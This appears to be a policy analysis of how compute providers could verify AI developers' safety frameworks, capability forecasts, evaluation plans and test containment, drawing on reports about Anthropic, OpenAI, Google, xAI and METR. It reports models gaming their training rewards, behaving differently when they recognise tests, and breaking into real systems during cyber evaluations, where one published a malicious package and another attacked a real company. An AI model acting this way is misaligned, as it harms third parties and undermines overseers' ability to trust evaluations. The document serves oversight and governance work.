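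One panel of forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, but another overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual result. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the virologists' was 40%, although the groups were too small to establish which was better.

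A forecast that a model will cross a biology threshold combines both kinds of prediction. The threshold usually refers to serious help for a novice, while most of the tests produce scores. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for converting such scores into estimates of risk, but concludes that the underlying evidence needs to improve. A provider could ask the developer to state separately the score it expects and the score at which it would treat the model as dangerous. The provider could check the first after training, and the second would at least be on record before anyone knew the result.

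### What developers have forecast about their own models

Developers have occasionally warned that a coming model might cross a capability threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections for models that might seriously help someone make biological or similar weapons. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its safety framework's "High" level of biological capability, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level.

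Both forecasts are weaker evidence of foresight than their apparent accuracy suggests. Neither included a numerical probability, and each company judged the outcome of its own forecast. Both companies applied the safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that their models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 so soon after the warning that the model's pretraining had probably begun by then and may have finished. A forecast that a provider requested before a training run would be harder to make.

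Pachocki's post contains two further predictions. The first is that "transformative capabilities" should follow as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Others could check the loss if OpenAI keeps publishing it, but they would disagree about what counts as transformative. The second is that AI could "conceivably" bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. No result in 2027 could contradict this prediction.

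| Kind of forecast | Example | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Time horizons double every seven months | Growth was about twice as fast | Where the industry is heading if the causes of progress stay the same |
| Survey | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | It had happened by April 2025 | What informed outsiders expect and how much they disagree |
| Company | Anthropic's next model may need ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic applied them as a precaution | What a developer's private results lead it to expect of a particular model |

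Only the company forecast concerns a particular model, and only the company has the trial results needed to make that forecast well. A provider can still use the other two forecasts as a check, although a developer that simply followed the older loss trend in 2026 would also have been wrong.

No frontier developer has published enough forecasts to establish a track record. Apart from those above, the best example is still OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss and coding score, which did not cover dangerous abilities. The risk-tier estimates required by the EU's Code of Practice could eventually fill the gap, but developers give them to the AI Office, so a provider would have to ask each developer for a copy.

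## Whether companies kept to their published safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework contains most of its promises about how it will respond to dangerous capabilities. A provider may therefore ask the developer to state that it will train the model under its framework. That statement contains four claims, which the provider can check in different ways and at different times.

| Claim | Type | How to check it | When |
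|---|---|---|---|
| The framework exists | Present fact | Ask for the document and its version number | Before the run |
| It contains certain commitments | Present fact | Compare the text with a list of what the provider wants | Before the run |
| It binds this run | Present fact and promise | Ask for a signed decision naming the run, the version and the person responsible | On the day the run begins |
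| The developer will follow it | Promise | Compare tests, safeguards and decisions with the text | During and after the run |

California's law already requires large developers to have a safety framework, so a provider learns little from the fact that a developer has one. It is less clear whether the framework applies to a particular training run, since much of it may apply only when the developer releases a model, after training on the provider's chips has finished. Anthropic's 2025 policy made an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". A company with such a rule should have a dated approval for each relevant run, and a provider could ask to see it.

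### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks and lists nine elements they tend to share. These include plans to test models during training and before and after deployment, to set up internal and external oversight, and to update the policy periodically. However, Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes, and xAI and Magic rely much more than most on numerical benchmarks.

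METR describes the frameworks without grading them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its 65 criteria are adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who makes the decisions. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 25% if the framework gives a few details and 100% if nothing is missing. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

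Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Cohere came last at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing clause for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without devising new clauses.

The totals depend heavily on what the graders look for. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counted things outside the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Scores on single criteria are more useful to a provider, particularly the ones that matter during training:

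- **Testing schedule.** Anthropic scored 100% for setting intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.
- **Halting development.** Nobody scored above 50% for a policy of stopping when safeguards are inadequate.
- **Measurable safeguards.** Nobody scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's filters.
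- **Outside findings.** All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what the documents promise, so a company with a long document would score well even if it ignored what it had written, and a company with good practices would score badly if its document was short.

The wording of a clause determines how much a provider could check later. These examples all come from the frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined.

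| Subject | More precise | Vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Amazon names its encryption standard, "AES-256 GCM" | xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Version 3.0: "from historical rates" |
| Revising the safety argument | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: it "will be updated" | Version 3.0: it "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
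| Outside audits | G42 promises "annual external audits to verify compliance" | OpenAI promises outside tests of safeguards only where it thinks them necessary |

An auditor could check in an afternoon whether Amazon uses that encryption standard, but almost any company could defend the claim that its security is "appropriate". The clause about research speed is more precise. It leaves open how to measure the rate of progress, but it at least prevents a company from treating a threefold speedup as normal.

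### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Two of the vaguer clauses in the table replaced more precise ones. When Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its framework in 2025, it also stopped listing the evidence it would use to monitor released models. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider no longer knows which body to ask for a decision. However, the revision extended the framework to new risks, including harmful manipulation of people.

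xAI's changes had a similar effect. Its February 2025 draft said the company "would" do various things, and the August version mostly says it "may". The draft committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version does not. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the version published in August left those thresholds out. This wasn't a breach, since the thresholds were only in a draft, but a provider that had read the draft in February would have had the wrong idea of what would apply in July.

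OpenAI's original framework, a trial version from 2023, promised a "dedicated workstream" to look for new categories of risk. The April 2025 revision instead lists conditions a risk must meet before OpenAI will track it, such as being plausible, measurable and severe. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the conditions, but note that it doesn't explain why the categories it leaves out fail to meet them.

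Anthropic made the most important change. Its 2025 policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for this, whereas Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification for their weaker clauses.

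*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the change. Calvin objected that Anthropic had given up its promise to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. He also called a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, weaker than the main policy and said it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

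Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biology questions. These are reasonable evidence that the company will accept some losses for safety, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations compelled it to adopt several of them. The argument about staying at the frontier is less reassuring to anyone relying on Anthropic's promises, because it could justify dropping any commitment that threatened the company's lead.

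A provider dealing with Anthropic would also have to specify which of the two documents it meant. If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, a statement that Anthropic "follows its published framework" could be true of that document without limiting how the company uses a new model before release.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes since the previous report to the capability threshold for automating AI research, the one for new biological and chemical weapons, the dates that the reports cover, the redaction rules and the review process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that another document will cover the speed of research as well as the release of dangerous models. A provider that signed a contract in December 2026 for a run in the spring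 would know that the developer's policies were about to change, but not how.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks allow a company to do less if its rivals do less. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted that if another developer had the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, though the company promises to announce publicly any change it makes under it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors, which version 2.0 did not. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous model might never reach it.

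The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. The argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one without making anybody safer. But if one company uses such a clause to relax its safeguards, a second can cite the first, and a third can cite both, until all of them have weaker protections than any would have chosen at the start.

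These clauses are also hard for a provider to monitor. Whether the developer may relax a safeguard depends on another company's model, which could appear at any time during the run. The provider could partly address this by asking the developer to give notice before using the clause and to name the rival model and the safeguard it intends to drop.

### Attesting to a dated version

Suppose a 90-day run begins on January 10 under version 5 of a framework, and the developer adopts a weaker version 6 on February 20. The statement "we are training this model under our safety framework" remains true throughout, so it doesn't protect the provider from the change. Under California's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes, the provider might not learn of version 6 until March 22, 71 days into the run.

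A better statement would name version 5 and its date, and promise to keep that version in force for this run unless the provider agrees to a change. The developer could still adopt stricter rules at once. Before weakening any rule, it would give the provider perhaps ten working days' notice, with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. The provider could then object, ask for other safeguards or, if the contract allows, suspend the run.

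Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that by January 1, 2027, it would build an internal method of getting past its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success. The archive records that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties run between April and September. Readers can therefore check the reported result against the original promise, but Anthropic made the comparison with the bug bounties itself.

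Holding a developer to one version of its framework addresses later changes to the text, but a developer with a vague framework may never need to change it. A company that says it "may" share its model with outside testers complies whether or not it does. A developer can also keep the same wording but interpret it differently when a model is ready for release. The provider could reduce that risk by asking the developer, before the training run, how it would apply its framework to a few specific results.

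### Whether companies did what they promised

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so by the time of their study and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Anyone could check this on public websites because the promise had a deadline and an observable result. The other Seoul commitments, such as assessing risks throughout a model's life, are much harder to check from outside.

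In 2025, Jennifer Wang and others graded 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept an earlier set of eight promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the company had disclosed nothing that counted as evidence, so its security could still have been excellent. A compute provider can go further than these researchers by requiring evidence as a condition of the contract.

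Some of the clearest evidence about adherence comes from companies' admissions, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its biology filters had been off for vendors' workers. Anthropic apparently intended to follow its policy, but one of its technical settings prevented it from doing so. An attestation of good faith would not have revealed this, whereas a test that sent a forbidden question through each of the company's systems probably would have.

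The companies have also paused work when they considered it necessary. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" in certain circumstances when a model reaches Critical, the highest risk level. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, and that Anthropic then paused some training and evaluations. On November 30, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

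Anthropic held back a model nine months after removing its promise to pause unilaterally. Because the company loses sales while it waits, the delay is evidence against the view that removing the promise meant Anthropic would never stop. But a provider could not have relied on the delay in advance, because Anthropic decided when to stop and will decide when it is satisfied enough to release the model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, not in training. A provider worried about what happens on its own chips would need a promise that covers training.

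### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the watchdog the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and therefore California's new AI safety law, by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

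OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this.

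Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

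OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but applied the cybersecurity safeguards anyway. It had no definitive test of autonomy either, but it relied on the substitute tests and didn't apply the additional safeguards. That may have been sensible if the substitute tests were good, but outsiders can't tell whether they were, and the framework didn't settle how much evidence was enough.

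California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. Even a court might find the case difficult, since the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith. But a provider could have asked OpenAI a yes-or-no question before training: "If the model is High in cybersecurity and your autonomy tests are inconclusive, will you apply the safeguards against misalignment?" Had OpenAI answered in writing, the dispute in February would have been about whether it did what it said, which is much easier to resolve than how to interpret its framework.

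### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

An outsider with access to confidential material might be able to settle questions like these. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. The results give some idea of how much such access helps.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how they used the model. METR, which saw additional private material, found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence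 alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15 and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web notes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but redacted nothing.

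Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Access to the internal version changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring. Examples left out of the public report led them to think it was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

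For a provider about to host the next training run, the reason for the low estimate matters more than the estimate. If the estimate is low mainly because current models aren't capable enough to do much harm, the same may not be true of a more capable successor. Anthropic could truthfully attest that METR had agreed with its assessment, and the provider could easily be more reassured by this than it should be.

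METR's access has since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and would have company computers and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. None of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study promised this much.

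On November 5, METR published the first results of a high-access assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Well-informed outsiders with extensive private data therefore could not confirm the statement "our last model was below the threshold," even though it seems like a present fact that an insider could look up.

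The public can check even less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

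Some of this difficulty would remain even without secrecy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims about safety "that can be cleanly verified or falsified".

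That criticism applies to judgements about how dangerous a model is, but much less to checks on whether a developer followed its own procedures. METR's reviews of the risk estimates did not set out to check this. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For a provider, such a review would be more useful if it covered a single run. A reviewer inside the company could check who approved the run and under which version of the framework, whether each scheduled test took place, and whether anyone changed or waived a rule along the way.

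## Planned evaluations compared with those carried out

Belfield suggests comparing a developer's early statements with its later system card. This needs no special access, so it is one of the easiest ways to check whether the developer kept its promises about testing. It works only if the developer files a testing plan before the training run that is specific enough for readers to notice when a test is missing or weaker than planned.

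### What a plan has to contain

Tests for the same danger differ greatly in time, cost and how much they reveal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment looks for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. In a threat simulation, novices or the model itself carry out a large part of an attack in a safe form. The Forum considers these too expensive to run for every model. A commitment to "assess biological risk" could mean any of the three, so the plan has to name the tests.

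An evaluation plan also has to set the timing of the tests. The Forum thinks tests for misuse by amateurs can wait until shortly before release, since amateurs can't use the model before it is released. A model that acts on its own, or that foreign spies could steal, may be dangerous during training, so tests for those risks have to be run on earlier checkpoints.

Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, can greatly change a test's result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A developer that planned ten attempts and made only one could publish a much more reassuring number under the same test name.

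The sample plan below is for the earlier example run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. The tests, numbers and evaluator, Northgate, are invented.

| Part | Specimen line | Who outside the developer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "We will test for help with biological weapons, for cyberattack skills and for attempts to evade oversight." | The public |
| Named tests | "We will use biology test B4, cyber test C7 and oversight test D2, and report all three scores." | The public |
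| Checkpoint | "We will save a copy for testing at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on about day 45, and tell the provider that day." | The provider |
| Tests at the checkpoint | "Our staff will run all three tests on that copy within a week." | No one |
| Evaluator and access | "Northgate will get the final model with its filters off and its reasoning visible." | The named evaluator |
| Time allowed | "Northgate will have 20 working days, ending at least five days before release." | The named evaluator |
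| Elicitation | "Our staff will spend 400 hours looking for prompts and tools that raise the scores." | No one |
| Result that triggers action | "If Northgate measures more than 60% on B4, or can't get a clear result, we will delay release until stronger safeguards are in place." | The named evaluator |
| Report | "We will publish every result, and list any test we dropped, on the day anyone but our named testers can first use the model." | The public |

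The lines that outsiders can't check affect how much a low score means, so they are worth rewriting. The developer could keep the copy from day 45 and later give it to Northgate, which could repeat the tests and look for better prompts itself. If Northgate got far higher scores than the developer in much less time, the 400 hours either didn't happen or achieved little.

### Reports that came late

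Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, Google's name for a short system card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that its documentation was "forthcoming". The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

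In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Google was hardly late by this schedule, but in August sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Much of the dispute depends on whether an experimental version that customers can already use counts as a release, which is why the specimen plan ties the report to the first day of outside use. Google may well have done all the testing it described, but for three weeks outsiders had nothing to compare the results with.

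OpenAI was late too. It published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after launching the product in February 2025.

A developer may also fail to publish a report when it updates an existing model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes a February 12, 2026 update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". It first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on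 the new model, which is plausible but unproven. A plan could avoid this dispute by requiring new tests whenever a score on a named benchmark rises by a set amount, regardless of which model produced it.

People can also disagree about whether a threshold applies to a particular model. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Unlike Google, xAI had published the score, so readers could judge the excuse for themselves. The exemption would have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the rule before the test.

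### How much time and access testers had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both accounts can be true, because days are enough for automated benchmarks by the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, but hardly enough for expert review followed by a second round of tests. If a developer committed in its plan to a number of working days for each type of test, readers could later see which types it had shortened.

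METR's accounts of its own work show how much access can vary. It described its testing of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 as relatively brief, and thought that more elicitation would probably have raised the scores. For GPT-5 that August, it had about four weeks before release. It could read some of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. However, METR could not verify most of the answers, and OpenAI had the right to approve the published report. A provider reading "METR tested this model" in a system card would not learn any of this unless the plan had set out the terms.

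In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anyone's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Tests run before release, however well planned, can't provide evidence from public use.

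Even that evidence was less complete than it seemed. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. This doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about the released model, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if somebody has looked for them.

Outsiders sometimes get more time after something has gone wrong. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate that break-in and three others runs for eight weeks, twice as long as METR had for GPT-5, and can be extended. No launch date depends on when the investigation finishes. The agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information.

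### The voluntary government review

Since August 2026 the US government has had its own voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. An executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design it. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring their cyberattack abilities. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

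The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

Officials presented the finished framework to companies on August 4. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), those at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish it, and it was still unpublished in October, when Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The public therefore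 knows the terms mostly from people who attended the briefings.

According to people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, though neither is clearly defined. Officials from several agencies will review the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. They prefer to receive models that are nearly ready for release. "Employees" will have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the review would also limit internal use of unreleased models.

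A developer could attest before training that it has joined the framework, and promise to submit its next model. It would struggle to predict whether the government will consider the model covered, because the threshold is secret. Tech Policy Press argues that a developer should be able to predict this before a training run ends. The best substitute for a prediction is a statement that the developer has asked the government about this model and received an answer.

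The review also does little to help a provider decide whether to start or continue a run, since officials want the model when training is almost over. The provider may never see the result. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause public reports on its own model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A statement that the government reviewed the model would be a poor substitute for a plan, because it leaves out which tests took place and their results.

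### What trial registration achieved in medicine

Medical researchers have much more experience comparing plans with results. Before a clinical trial begins, they register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after a year, so that they can't later report only the ones that came out well. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading journals against their registrations or earlier protocols. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The researchers wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

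These were prominent trials, expert editors handled the papers, and the plans were available before publication. Registration made it possible to detect the switches but did not prevent them, and most were not corrected even after someone pointed them out. A provider that collects testing plans should therefore decide in advance who will compare them with the system cards and what happens if they don't match.

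The analogy with drug trials has limits. An undeclared extra outcome in a drug trial is suspicious because the company usually hopes for a large effect and may have picked the outcome for its result. An AI developer usually hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so an extra test is mostly welcome and a dropped one is the greater worry. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, whereas a drug stays the same throughout most trials. Trial registers are public, but publishing the questions in a weapons test could help attackers or let the answers into training data, so an auditor would have to hold that part of the plan.

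### When an honest plan has to change

A test becomes saturated when every new model scores close to 100%, because it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the exercises Anthropic ran. For Claude Mythos 5, the company also used newer benchmarks that measure whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. Limiting Anthropic to a plan that listed only Cybench would have made its testing worse.

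Schedules can slip for good reasons too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them, and after the July incidents it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Any plan with fixed calendar dates would have missed at least one of them. Deadlines set relative to a stage of training accommodate such delays better, although the parties have to agree whether discarded work counts toward reaching that stage.

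The hardest problem for an evaluation plan is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, got an early copy of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. A developer that had promised in its plan to have Apollo test the model would have kept that promise but learned very little.

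Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real situations. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly and mistakenly stated that the real internet was a simulation. A developer can't solve this problem by promising a realistic test, but it can promise to report how often the model mentions being tested and to treat the result as inconclusive if that rate exceeds an agreed limit.

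A plan can allow all these changes and stay checkable if the developer records each one before anyone sees the new model's result on the affected test. The record would contain the same details as a notice of a framework change, and an independent auditor would keep a dated copy. Changes that reduce an outside evaluator's time or access would also need that evaluator's signature. The developer could suspend a test immediately for safety reasons, but could not release the model until the test had been carried out.

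When a developer replaces a test, it should also run the new one on its previous model. Suppose that model scored 96% on B4, the biology test in the specimen plan, and the developer moves to a harder test, B5. If the previous model scores 55% on B5 and the new model scores 70%, the new model is stronger. Without the previous model's B5 score, a reader might compare 70% with 96% and think the new model was weaker. The developer would also have to set the trigger for B5 before testing the new model, because otherwise it could choose one just above whatever score the model got.

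### Keeping the tests contained

A plan also has to cover the safety of the tests, because developers often test unreleased models with their usual safeguards turned off. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Irregular, an outside firm, supplied all four exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and another attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

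| What Anthropic assumed | What was true | What someone could have attested |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment was cut off from the internet | A misconfiguration had left the connection open | "We checked every network path before this run, and only the connection to the model was open." |
| The models could complete the exercises inside that environment | In at least two exercises, the model had trouble reaching its intended target | "We have confirmed that this task is solvable within its limits." |
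| The models would stay within the exercise | No prompt listed the systems they were allowed to attack | "Every prompt lists the permitted targets and forbids all others." |
| The environment's setup was protection enough | Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards | "A monitor is running that can stop the test." |
| Testing before release would reveal serious misbehaviour | It gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe | "We ran these tests", but not "these tests are sufficient" |

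Most of the statements in the last column describe present facts that a person could have checked in minutes or hours. A general promise to "test safely" would not have helped, because both companies believed they were doing so. Neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July, although the earliest incident was in January.

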